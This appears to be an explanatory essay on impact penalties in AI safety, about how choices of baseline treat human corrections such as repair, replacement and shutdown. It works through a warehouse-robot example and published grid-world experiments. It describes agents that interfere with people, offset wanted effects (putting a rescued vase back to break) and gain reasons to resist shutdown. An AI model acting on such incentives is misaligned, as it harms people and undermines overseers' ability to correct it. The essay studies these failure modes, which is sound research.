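# Should an AI's counterfactual baseline include the corrections humans would later make?

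## What a baseline is and how human corrections enter it

An AI system pursuing a goal can change many things that aren't part of the goal. Some safety proposals try to limit those changes by comparing the results of the system's actions with a baseline, which is either the state of the world before the system acted or what would have happened if it had acted differently or not at all. The further the world departs from the baseline, the lower the system's score.

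The alternative course of events usually includes people who react to what the system does. Its owners might have restarted it, repaired it or given its work to something else if it had done nothing, or switched it off and cleaned up if it had done damage. A designer has to decide which of these reactions to include in the baseline, and that decision changes which behaviour earns the AI the highest score.

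Suppose a warehouse robot has to clear the boxes from an aisle that also holds two glass lamps, which don't need to be moved. A supervisor inspects the aisle every hour, on the hour, and can then stop, reprogram or replace the robot, or repair anything it has broken.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that was unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. If the robot drives through the lamps to take the shortest way to the boxes, the broken glass is a side effect because the robot could have gone around the lamps.

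A designer can tell the robot to leave the lamps alone, but can't do the same for everything else in the building. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits what the designer wants into a part about the task and a part about how to treat the surroundings, whatever the task. The second part is much easier to get wrong, since it would have to cover everything that could happen. A general penalty on change is a rough substitute for it. It relies on people having already arranged the world more or less to suit themselves, so that large changes are more likely to spoil it than to improve it.

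### Terms from reinforcement learning

Most of these proposals use the language of reinforcement learning, a class of methods for making decisions in sequence, surveyed in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An agent (the robot) interacts with an environment (the warehouse) one time step at a time. The state is a description of the world at one step, here the positions of the robot, the boxes, the lamps and the supervisor. An action is what the robot does in that step, and a policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The reward is a number that measures how good an action was in the state where the robot took it.

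Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. With one step per minute and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward an hour away counts for about 55 per cent of its face value. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

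Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, the sum starts from $s_0 = s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ now and chooses as well as possible afterwards.

What might happen depends on the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The supervisor is part of the environment, so these probabilities account for the hourly visit and whatever the supervisor decides on finding a broken lamp, just as they account for gravity and the battery charge.

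Many baselines also need an action that amounts to doing nothing, the no-op. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give it the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. That is easy to arrange in a simulation. In the AXRP interview Krakovna conceded that doing nothing is not so well defined in the real world. (A robot parked across the aisle is still in somebody's way.)

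### The penalty

An early version of the idea appears in Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their AI maximises $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ measures impact, and $\mu$ sets the importance of low impact relative to the task. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never came on, because noise in a wire happened to block the start-up signal. Krakovna and colleagues work step by step instead. At each step $t$ the agent receives

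$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

The designer subtracts an impact penalty from the first term, which is the ordinary reward for the action. Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that actually results, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state for the same moment, and the deviation measure $d$ measures how far apart the two are. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily deviation counts against the task. With a suitable $\beta$, an agent will go around a vase, because walking through it saves only a little time, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

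The baseline determines which changes count as the agent's doing, and the deviation measure determines how much each change counts, so they fail in different ways. They are also separate choices, since any measure of distance between states works with any baseline. The three standard baselines are the world's starting state, the state that would have followed if the agent had never acted, and the state that would have followed if it had skipped only its latest action.

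*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds a third ingredient, a model that predicts the effects of actions. Of the three, this one matters most for human corrections. Once an AI has acted, nobody can observe its baseline, so any claim about what the supervisor "would have done" is a prediction from a model of the supervisor.

### Measuring the deviation

Physical distance is a poor measure of deviation. Naiff and Goel relay an example of an AI whose actions very slightly alter the Earth's balance, which noticeably shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. If deviation were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone alive would count as a far smaller change. The usual measures therefore compare what the agent could still bring about from each state.

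All of them start from reachability. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. If $\gamma_r = 1$, delay costs nothing, and the formula gives the best chance of ever getting from $x$ to $y$. Krakovna and colleagues compare three measures, writing $s$ for the actual state and $s'$ for the baseline state.

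Unreachability is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s; s') = 1 - R(s; s')$$

Relative reachability is the average loss of access to all states $x$ in the set $S$ of possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

The attainable utility measure replaces states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function $g$, and asks how well the agent could do at each goal if it tried:

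$$d_{AU}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_g(s') - V_g(s)\big|$$

$V_g$ is the highest value attainable under $g$. The vertical bars make both gains and losses in ability count, whereas relative reachability as written above counts only losses.

The aisle example shows the differences. It leaves out the supervisor for now and ignores discounting. The robot can break lamps but not mend them, and a fire door at the end of the aisle will lock permanently unless the robot wedges it open. There are six possible states, since two, one or no lamps can be whole and the door can be open or locked. In the baseline, both lamps are whole and the door is locked. One auxiliary goal pays 1 at the end of the shift if both lamps are whole, another pays 1 if at least one lamp is whole, and a third pays 1 if the door is open.

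| What the robot does | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks one lamp | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Breaks both lamps | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Wedges the door open | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Unreachability gives the same penalty for breaking one lamp as for breaking two, so a robot that has broken one has no further reason to spare the other. The other two measures give a larger penalty for breaking both. Only attainable utility penalizes wedging the door open, because doing so closes off nothing and gives the robot an ability it would otherwise have lacked. This difference matters when the ability gained is the ability to avoid shutdown.

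Krakovna and colleagues confirmed the weakness of unreachability in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it, but the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement. Unreachability was therefore at its maximum on both routes, and agents with that penalty took the short one under every baseline. Agents with the other two measures followed the safe route almost perfectly under every baseline.

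The attainable utility measure comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. Their version uses Q-values and compares an action directly with the no-op $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

They then divide the penalty by the total the agent could attain after a no-op and multiply it by a weight $\lambda$, which serves the same purpose as $\beta$. The auxiliary goals did not have to resemble what the designers cared about. In the experiments, as few as five randomly drawn goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. The choice of weight mattered more. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but also ended the episode, which removed all the agent's abilities and so incurred a penalty of $\lambda$. The net reward for success was therefore $1-\lambda$, and with $\lambda$ above 1 the agent never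 finished its task. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the same kind of penalty to language-model agents, using overseers' scores instead of Q-values and, typically, "defer or no-op" as the baseline action.

If the supervisor is present again and the robot breaks a lamp at 10:20, the supervisor will certainly replace it at 11:00. Because the transition function includes the supervisor's behavior, the state with two whole lamps is reachable again after 40 one-minute steps. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, its reachability is about 0.67, so the unreachability penalty falls from 1 to about 0.33. Without discounting, the penalty falls to zero. An expected repair can therefore reduce the robot's penalty for breakage even if the baseline state contains no corrections. Keeping human corrections out of an impact penalty requires checking the deviation measure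 as well as the baseline.

### Kinds of correction

"Correction" here means any human action that stops, changes or replaces an AI, or repairs what it did. The supervisor's four options are all corrections, but they affect different things.

Stopping or reprogramming the robot corrects the AI itself. A stopped robot can pursue almost no goal, so nearly all of its attainable utilities fall sharply. A reprogrammed robot keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue a different reward.

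Replacement changes who does the task. Suppose the robot stands idle from ten o'clock, the supervisor brings in another at eleven, and the second robot clears the aisle by noon. At noon, the aisle is clear in a baseline that includes the replacement but still full of boxes in one that leaves it out, so clearing the aisle counts as a deviation from the second baseline.

Repair restores the robot's surroundings, so it determines how long damage lasts, and it can be done without touching the robot. One visit may combine all of these corrections, but a designer can still include some in the baseline and not others. The reasons for including a replacement may not apply to a repair.

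It also matters whether the correction follows the robot's action or its inaction. If the robot acts, the supervisor arrives at eleven to find a half-cleared aisle and broken glass, and responds to that. If it does nothing, the supervisor finds untouched boxes and a motionless machine, and will probably suspect a fault. Armstrong and Levinstein remarked in a footnote that if their AI failed to start, people would likely just try turning it on again. The discussion under *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, a 2018 post by Alexander Turner, raises the related possibility that people would abandon the design and try another variant.

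When the comparison is with a robot that never acted, corrections to an idle robot belong to the baseline state $s'$, and corrections to an active one belong to the actual state $s$. Mixing them up produces nonsense. If the designer copies the supervisor's conduct from the world where the robot acted into the world where it did not, the supervisor walks in at eleven with a new lamp to replace one that nobody broke. A baseline therefore has to say what the people in it observe as well as what the AI does. (A baseline that describes events which did not happen is a counterfactual baseline. The phrase has an unrelated meaning in multi-agent learning, where *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) uses it for an average over one agent's possible actions while the other agents' actions stay the same.)

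### What a predicted correction is for

A designer can use the prediction that the supervisor will stop the robot at eleven to set the baseline for the penalty, to inform the robot's planning, or to judge whether the robot's objective was a good one. Counting the predicted correction may be right for one of these uses and wrong for another.

The prediction helps determine the baseline state used in the penalty. Changing the prediction changes the robot's penalty for a given result, but not the robot's own expectations about the future.

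When a robot plans, its prediction that a human will stop it is part of its transition function. If it expects to be stopped at eleven, it expects no task reward after that, whatever its baseline contains. Removing the supervisor from the baseline leaves in place this expectation and any reason it gives the robot to resist shutdown. A robot could also plan as though no one would ever stop it, while its penalty compares the world with one in which someone does.

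The prediction that humans will later make corrections can serve as a standard for judging an objective without appearing in the robot's calculations. Turner and colleagues treat writing a reward function as a game in rounds: the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, the designers correct what went wrong, and the agent optimises the new version. A good objective lets the agent do well by the correct reward function over the whole game, early mistakes included. In their example, which is similar to the warehouse case, a factory robot with a faulty reward breaks expensive equipment, and fixing the reward the same afternoon does not restore the equipment. Later correction is the reason for preserving options, but the penalty itself contains only auxiliary goals and a no-op.

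*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses a baseline as a standard, and explicitly distinguishes it from the baselines that constrain an agent's impact. The baseline value is the total reward, measured by the designer's true preferences, that the world would yield if no one deployed the agent. An agent that achieves less than this has done harm. The harm is more catastrophic the further performance falls below the baseline towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

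In the paper's no-agent world, people keep improving things, which raises the threshold considerably. In its worked example, a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from the condition people had already brought the world to, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. An agent that achieved 5 would count as harmful against this baseline, but as beneficial against one that froze the world on the day of deployment. The paper calls its choice of distributions quite arbitrary, so the near-even split means little outside the grid.

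The same gap can arise with the robot. Suppose it clears the aisle but breaks a lamp. If the supervisor would otherwise have brought in a careful replacement by noon, deploying the robot saved an hour or two but broke a lamp. If the boxes would otherwise have stayed where they were, deploying it may well have been worthwhile. Whether deployment was worthwhile clearly depends on the replacement, but the designer can accept that without including the replacement in the penalty.

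## Three standard baselines and what each counts as the AI's doing

To compute an impact penalty, a designer needs one particular baseline state $s'_{t+1}$ to compare with the actual state $s_{t+1}$. The three standard choices can all use the same model of the world, but they differ in how much of the AI's past behaviour they take away. Let $T(s,a)$ be the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and let $T_\varnothing^{\,k}(s)$ be the state that follows $k$ no-ops in a row from $s$. (In a partly random world, both are random draws.)

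$$\text{Starting state:}\quad s'_{t+1} = s_0$$

$$\text{Inaction:}\quad s'_{t+1} = T_\varnothing^{\,t+1}(s_0)$$

$$\text{Stepwise inaction:}\quad s'_{t+1} = T_\varnothing(s_t)$$

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the AI had done nothing since it began. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, leaves out only the AI's latest action.

An idle AI is not quite the same as an undeployed one because, as Lindner and colleagues note, its mere presence can influence the environment. For example, a supervisor may try to restart a motionless robot.

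### One morning in the warehouse

The warehouse robot starts at 10:00 and acts once a minute. At 10:10 a packer takes the left-hand lamp for a customer's order. She would have done this whatever the robot did. At 10:20 the robot drives into the right-hand lamp and breaks it. At 11:00 the supervisor finds the glass, puts in a new lamp and switches the robot off, with half the boxes still in the aisle. If the robot had stood idle, a second robot would have replaced it at 11:00 and cleared the aisle by noon, as before.

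The starting-state baseline always compares the current state with the state at ten o'clock. The missing left-hand lamp counts against the robot as if the robot had removed it, so the robot could lower its penalty by blocking the packer. That would be interference, which means stopping changes that people or nature would have brought about without the AI. The supervisor's new lamp lowers the penalty because it brings the aisle closer to its original condition, while the switch-off is another departure from that condition. This baseline doesn't filter out any human actions. But it is easy to compute, because the designer needs only a record of the state at ten o'clock and no prediction of what anyone would have done.

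With the inaction baseline, the packer's errand happens in both worlds and cancels out. The broken lamp counts for the forty minutes until the repair. At eleven the supervisor finds an idle robot in the baseline and fetches another, while in reality she finds broken glass and switches the robot off. Neither response cancels out, because each is a reaction to something that happened in only one of the worlds. By noon the aisle is clear in the baseline but still half full of boxes in reality, and those boxes count against the robot even though the supervisor stopped it.

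With the stepwise baseline, the packer's errand again cancels out. If the robot had paused for a minute at 10:20, the right-hand lamp would have stayed whole, so the breakage counts as the robot's doing. A minute later it no longer counts, because the lamp is now broken whether or not the robot pauses. At eleven the supervisor will find the glass whatever the robot does in that minute, so the repair and the switch-off also cancel out. There is no second robot in this baseline because there is no idle hour for the supervisor to react to.

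| What a person does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The packer takes a lamp, as planned | Changes the penalty | Cancels out | Cancels out |
| The supervisor repairs the damage and stops the robot | Changes the penalty | Changes the penalty | Cancels out |
| The supervisor would have replaced an idle robot | Plays no part | Changes the penalty | Plays no part |

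Turner and colleagues intended the stepwise baseline to account for the responses of other agents, such as humans. They also interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit the designer's real goal. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged things well. The inaction baseline assumes that the world comes to suit the goal through processes already under way when the AI began, and the stepwise baseline assumes that this happens through processes that keep adjusting to what the AI does.

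### Inaction rollouts

The simplest stepwise baseline misses delayed effects because it compares the actual world with one in which the AI skipped only its latest action. Suppose an AI drops a vase from a high building and the vase takes four steps to reach the ground. When the AI lets go, the vase is in the air in one world and in the AI's grip in the other, but it hasn't broken in either. When the vase shatters four steps later, it would also have shattered if the AI had skipped its latest action, so this baseline never counts the breakage as the AI's doing.

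The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of how events would unfold if the AI did nothing from a given state on. The designer runs one rollout from the state after the action and another from the state after a no-op, and compares them at the same moment, $k$ steps after the decision:

$$T_\varnothing^{\,k-1}\big(T(s_t,a_t)\big)\quad\text{against}\quad T_\varnothing^{\,k}(s_t)$$

The vase breaks in the first rollout but not in the second, so the penalty applies at the moment of release. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, planning agents ran both predictions up to the ninth time step and compared how well they could achieve the auxiliary goals from each resulting state.

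These rollouts assume that the AI takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that an AI evaluating a jump this way can't account for how it would land. They suggest predicting an action's consequences with the policy the AI will actually follow, and using inaction only for the baseline.

Rollouts also bring human reactions back into the stepwise comparison. When the robot breaks the lamp at 10:20, it then stands idle in both rollouts, so the supervisor's response to idleness mostly cancels out, but her response to the broken glass occurs in only one. If the rollouts stop at 10:50, the robot is penalized for the broken lamp. If they run until noon and the designer compares only the final states, the robot gets no penalty because the supervisor has already replaced the lamp.

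### The Sushi and Vase experiments

*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018) is the first version of the paper that later adopted the stepwise baseline. In it, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested agents in a small grid world with a conveyor belt. The belt carries an object one cell to the right after each of the agent's actions, and the agent can push the object off the belt by stepping into its cell. Each run lasts 20 steps.

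In the Sushi version, the object is a dish that a person eats when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns nothing for touching it. In the Vase version, the object is a vase that falls off the end and breaks, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off the belt. That reward is the only difference between the two worlds. The researchers gave each agent a score it could not observe, which was 50 if the person ate the sushi or the vase survived, and 0 otherwise.

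The three deviation measures compared were relative reachability without discounting, a plain distance, and a reset penalty. The plain distance added up the differences in the positions of the agent and the object. The reset penalty measured how hard it was to get back to the starting state, so it worked only with the starting-state baseline.

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi score | Vase score |
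|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Near 50 | Near 50 |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Near 0 | Near 50 |
| Distance | Inaction | Near 50 | Near 0 |
| Distance | Starting state | Near 0 | Near 50 |
| Reset | Starting state | Near 0 | Near 50 |

Every agent with the starting-state baseline took the sushi away from the person. The same agents did well with the vase, but this is weak evidence in their favour because they kept the object off the end of the belt in both worlds, and the designer wanted that only in the vase world.

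The distance measure with the inaction baseline also failed. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward of 50, and put the vase back, so that it broke. This is offsetting, in which an AI undoes its own effects, including wanted ones, to return to the baseline. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step the vase stays whole. Once the agent has its reward, it has nothing to gain by keeping the vase safe. Raising the weight on the penalty didn't help, because above a threshold the agent left the vase on the belt and let it fall.

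A distance is symmetric, so it penalizes preventing an irreversible event as much as causing it. Relative reachability is asymmetric: an agent holding a whole vase can still reach the state in which the vase is broken, so it incurs no penalty for rescuing the vase and has no reason to put it back. The same asymmetry makes the good Sushi score less reassuring. In a small fraction of runs, the relative reachability agent accidentally knocked the sushi off the belt and then had no reason to return it. The penalty made the agent indifferent to the person's meal and would not have stopped an agent with something to gain from taking the dish.

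These tests did not include the stepwise baseline. Turner and colleagues later compared all three baselines, changing one design choice at a time in their attainable utility method. One test world repeated the vase rescue, with a reward of 1 for the rescue and a hidden penalty of 2 for putting the vase back. In another, the agent could block a pallet moving towards a person. The starting-state version blocked the pallet, the inaction version put the vase back, and the stepwise version did neither.

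Relative reachability with the inaction baseline also put the vase back in this test, although it had kept the vase safe in the earlier one. The results differed because of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.996, the broken-vase state counts as slightly less reachable from a whole vase because it takes time to reach. The agent incurs a small penalty for this at every step until it puts the vase back.

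In the environments that tested interference, people only did what they were going to do anyway. The diner eats when the dish arrives, and nobody inspects the agent's work or tries to correct it. The experiments therefore test how well each baseline filters out actions people had already planned, such as a packer's errand, but not how it treats a supervisor's reaction to glass the agent broke.

### The open door and the red light

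By 2020 the stepwise baseline was the usual recommendation, since it gave an AI no reason to interfere or to offset. Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that some offsetting is good, and that the stepwise baseline removes the AI's reason to do that kind too.

In one of her examples, an AI must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, strangers may come in, or, in a later version, the wind knocks over a vase. If the penalty is 10 for a broken vase and 1 for each extra action, the AI incurs the 10 when it opens the door, because a rollout predicts that the door will stay open and the vase will break. A moment later, the door is open whether or not the AI skips its latest action, so the broken vase is now part of the default outcome. Closing the door would not cancel the earlier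 penalty and would raise the total from 10 to 11, so the AI walks away and leaves it open.

Under the inaction baseline, the AI is still at home and the vase is whole. Ignoring the moment when the door stands open, the penalty is 10 for walking away and 1 for closing the door, so the AI closes the door.

The red light example works the same way, with higher stakes. An AI has to drive along a straight road, and a pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. Once the AI has accelerated, doing nothing keeps the car moving at a constant speed. The initial rollout predicts the collision, so the AI receives a penalty for it when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the AI receives no further penalty for driving on and would probably receive one for braking. In the inaction baseline, the car is still parked and the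 pedestrian is alive, which gives the AI a reason to stop.

Braking undoes the acceleration, and closing the door undoes the opening, just as putting the vase back on the belt undoes the rescue. Vika separates good offsetting from bad by asking whether the effect being undone is part of the task. Saving the vase is the task, whereas opening the door is only a means of getting to the store. A penalty based on the stepwise baseline can't make this distinction, because it removes the incentive for all offsetting.

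Her preferred fix is to return to the inaction baseline and use the task reward to protect the wanted effects. Instead of a single reward for taking the vase off the belt, the AI would receive a reward of 1 for every step the vase was intact. As long as that reward outweighed the penalty, the AI would do worse by putting the vase back. The designer would only have to specify what the task is meant to achieve.

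Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the AI ignore harmful side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no single finished state, because they give rewards throughout. And an AI that keeps receiving rewards after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being shut down. For example, a robot that receives a reward of 1 for every minute the aisle stays clear would lose rewards if it were switched off at noon, whereas a robot that had already received a single reward would lose nothing. In this case, fixing the baseline problem gives the AI more reason to resist correction.

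They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. A baseline could then stop the AI from undoing the effects of reaching the goal, while leaving it free to undo other effects. This would work for tasks with a clear goal state, if someone could draw the graph.

Vika also offers a fallback for tasks with occasional rewards and no bonuses for partial progress. Each time the AI receives a reward, the designer restarts the inaction baseline from the current state. After the rescue, the new baseline begins with the vase off the belt, so the AI no longer has a reason to put it back. Delayed effects still require rollouts at each restart and at the end. Each restart also adds to the baseline whatever people have done so far in response to the AI, so a repair that counted before the reward no longer counts afterward.

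The inaction baseline is also less suited to standard learning algorithms than the stepwise baseline, because it depends on how many steps have passed since the AI began, while the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state. Vika suggests either drawing a single baseline state at random from the inaction rollout or applying one penalty at the start by comparing the predicted outcomes of the AI's whole policy with those of inaction.

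Not all researchers have followed this advice. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, because that baseline penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction. The stepwise penalty is also inconsistent over time, a flaw that matters most when an AI can build other AIs.

Undoing an AI's change can become harmful as time passes. Naiff and Goel observe that people may since have made decisions that depend on the change. Closing a door a minute after opening it is harmless, but if the robot clears the aisle in the morning and the packers move their bench into it after lunch, putting the boxes back would do more damage than leaving them out.

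Their "future inaction" baseline compares the AI's plans with a world in which it does nothing from now on:

$$s'_{t+\tau} = T_\varnothing^{\,\tau}(s_t), \qquad \tau > 0$$

In the stepwise baseline with a rollout, the AI takes one action and then does nothing. If it chooses a whole policy for a window of the next $\tau$ steps, the baseline becomes an inaction baseline that restarts at each decision. An AI with this baseline has a reason to close the door if it can do so within the window, but no reason to reverse last month's work. The baseline doesn't count effects that appear after the window, and doing nothing may be dangerous, as it is for a car entering a bend. The baseline includes everything people have done so far in response to the AI, but the designer still has to predict what they would do if the AI suddenly stopped.

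### A definition of interference

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave interference a formal test. They replace the penalty with an auxiliary reward for remaining able to carry out other tasks later in the same environment. Let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. Set the reward for the current task to zero, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total auxiliary reward, discounted for delay, that a policy $\pi$ then earns from the start. The AI has an interference incentive if there is a policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ for which

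$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

Without a task, the AI has no good reason to depart from the default. If departing still increases its total reward, the increase comes from the auxiliary reward.

A two-state example shows how easily this happens. Food is on a plate, and by default a person eats it. The AI can prevent this at every step, but it can't bring the food back once it has been eaten. Let $F(0)$ be the probability that a future task needs the food on the plate, and $F(1)$ the probability that it needs the plate empty. By the paper's calculation, the AI has an incentive to interfere whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it has a reason to stop the person from eating unless the task that needs an empty plate is at least 100 times as likely as the task that needs the food.

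The remedy is a second, imaginary agent. The designer runs the baseline policy from the start for as many steps as the AI has taken, and places this reference agent in the state that results. The AI then earns credit for a future task only if both agents could complete it, and only as quickly as the slower of the two:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

$N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the AI needs to reach the goal of task $i$, and $N_i(s')$ is the number the reference agent needs. By default the person has eaten the food, so the reference agent can't complete any task that requires it, and the AI gets no auxiliary reward for saving it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment, no policy gets more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy.

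They also tested this in a version of Sushi with a separate goal for the agent to reach. The agent interfered with the sushi once per run without a baseline policy and never with one. When a small neural network estimated the future rewards, adding the baseline policy reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per run to 0.05. An agent with a plain reward for being able to return to the starting state left the sushi alone, unlike the reset agent of 2018. The moving belt made the starting state unreachable whatever this agent did, so it could not recover any reward by interfering.

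The baseline policy describes what happens by default, which may be bad. A commenter on Vika's post asked whether a baseline should distinguish defaults that ought to happen from those that ought not to. Vika replied that a baseline is meant to filter out effects the AI did not cause, and that specifying what ought to happen would usually require human input for each environment. On this view, a human correction belongs in the baseline if people would in fact make it, whether or not it is wise.

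Chance complicates the definition. Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI in a room where a human walks in and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The AI should not interfere when the human knocks over the vase, and it should not break the vase itself when the human doesn't.

Suppose that one future task requires the vase to be intact, and ignore delay. If the AI doesn't interfere, the vase survives with probability 0.9. If the baseline is a separate random draw, the vase also survives there with probability 0.9, so it survives in both worlds with probability 0.81. Guarding the vase raises that probability to 0.9, which gives the AI a reason to obstruct the human.

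If both worlds have the same luck, the human stumbles in both or in neither. The probability that the vase survives in both worlds is then 0.9 whether or not the AI guards it, so the AI no longer has a reason to obstruct the human. If the AI breaks the vase, it still loses its reward in the 90% of cases where the vase would have survived. The baseline must therefore be one specific counterfactual, in which this human either was or was not going to stumble, rather than an average over possible outcomes. Likewise, if a supervisor replaces an idle robot on some mornings and leaves it until the afternoon on others, the baseline must include what she would have done on the morning in question.

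In a simulation, a programmer can arrange this by reusing the same random numbers. Krakovna and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to do so outside one. A single counterfactual is also fragile in a chaotic world, where the AI's smallest movement may change the weather or when the supervisor looks up. Almost any action then leads to a large deviation from the baseline, so the AI either does nothing or needs a penalty so weak that it no longer prevents real damage.

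Lindner and colleagues therefore follow Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare probabilities, averaging over every disturbance the AI did not cause. An AI that left the human alone would then match the baseline, since the vase would break 10% of the time in both cases. But if the comparison covered only the condition of the vase, an AI that kept the human away and broke the vase itself 10% of the time would also match.

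## What people would do if the AI did nothing: retries, replacements and backups

An inaction baseline requires predicting how people would respond if the AI did nothing. The more retries, redesigns and replacements the prediction includes, the less the AI's own actions seem to add.

### A chance event that keeps the AI off

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which noise happens to block the AI's start-up signal. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. In one version of the penalty, the designers pick millions or billions of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of readings $V$ is with and without its activation, and the largest gap is the penalty:

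$$R = \max_V \big|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\big|$$

Armstrong had used the idea earlier, in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, where the chance event erases an AI's source code during transmission. The AI still has to locate that event in its model of the world, but he thought this much simpler than dealing with the difficulties of other kinds of counterfactual. The designers can also make the event as rare as they like, because $P(V \mid \neg X)$ doesn't depend on how often it happens, so they can use the AI almost every time they try.

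The problem is how people would react in the $\neg X$ world. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that people would probably just try again, and that such an unlikely failure would make those people question their probability estimates.

A retry makes the comparison almost useless. Suppose the supervisor presses the robot's start button at 10:00, nothing happens, and she presses it again at 10:05. The restarted robot runs the same program, so if that program breaks both lamps, they are broken in both worlds by noon. The penalty at noon is close to zero whatever the robot does, because the comparison measures only the effects of a five-minute delay.

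Armstrong's remedy, to which the footnote refers, is a signal that passes through two gates. The outer gate blocks it 1% of the time. If the signal gets past, an inner gate blocks it with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. People can't tell which gate stopped the signal, but the AI's baseline is specifically the world in which the inner gate did. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the outer gate blocks the signal with probability 0.01 and the inner gate with probability $0.99 \times 0.000001 = 0.00000099$. After a failure, people would therefore infer

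$$P(\text{outer gate} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.00000099} \approx 0.9999$$

They would be about 99.99% sure that the outer gate was responsible, so in the AI's baseline they would act as they do after an ordinary 1% failure.

The outer gate deals with the doubts about probability. Suppose people think there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the wiring is faulty and always blocks the signal. If the one-in-a-million gate were the only one, a failure would be a hundred times as likely to come from a fault as from the gate, and people would start taking the machine apart. With the outer gate in place, a failure is a hundred times as likely to come from the gates as from a fault.

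The gates don't prevent retries by themselves. Armstrong answers that a 1% event is common enough to plan for, so people can commit themselves in advance or arrange some kind of insurance, instead of simply pressing the button again. The commitment has to be genuine, because the baseline is a prediction of what people would really do. If the supervisor would break her promise half the time, the baseline includes a restarted robot with probability 0.5, and $R$ for a lamp that the robot is certain to break falls from 1 to about 0.5. If she keeps the promise, she goes without the robot's work one day in a hundred. She may still send for a person with a trolley instead, since she has only promised not to restart this robot.

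Armstrong and Levinstein also recommend a sealed box that hides whether the AI is running, so people can't react if it isn't, at least until they open the box to collect the results.

For keeping later start-up attempts out of the AI's calculations, the footnote suggests adapting a method from *Acausal trade barriers*. That post concerns two AIs that can't affect each other but cooperate because each expects the other to reason the same way. Each gains 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. The remedy subtracts from each AI's utility $u$ the amount it could expect if it never came on:

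$$u' = u - \mathbb{E}[u \mid \neg X]$$

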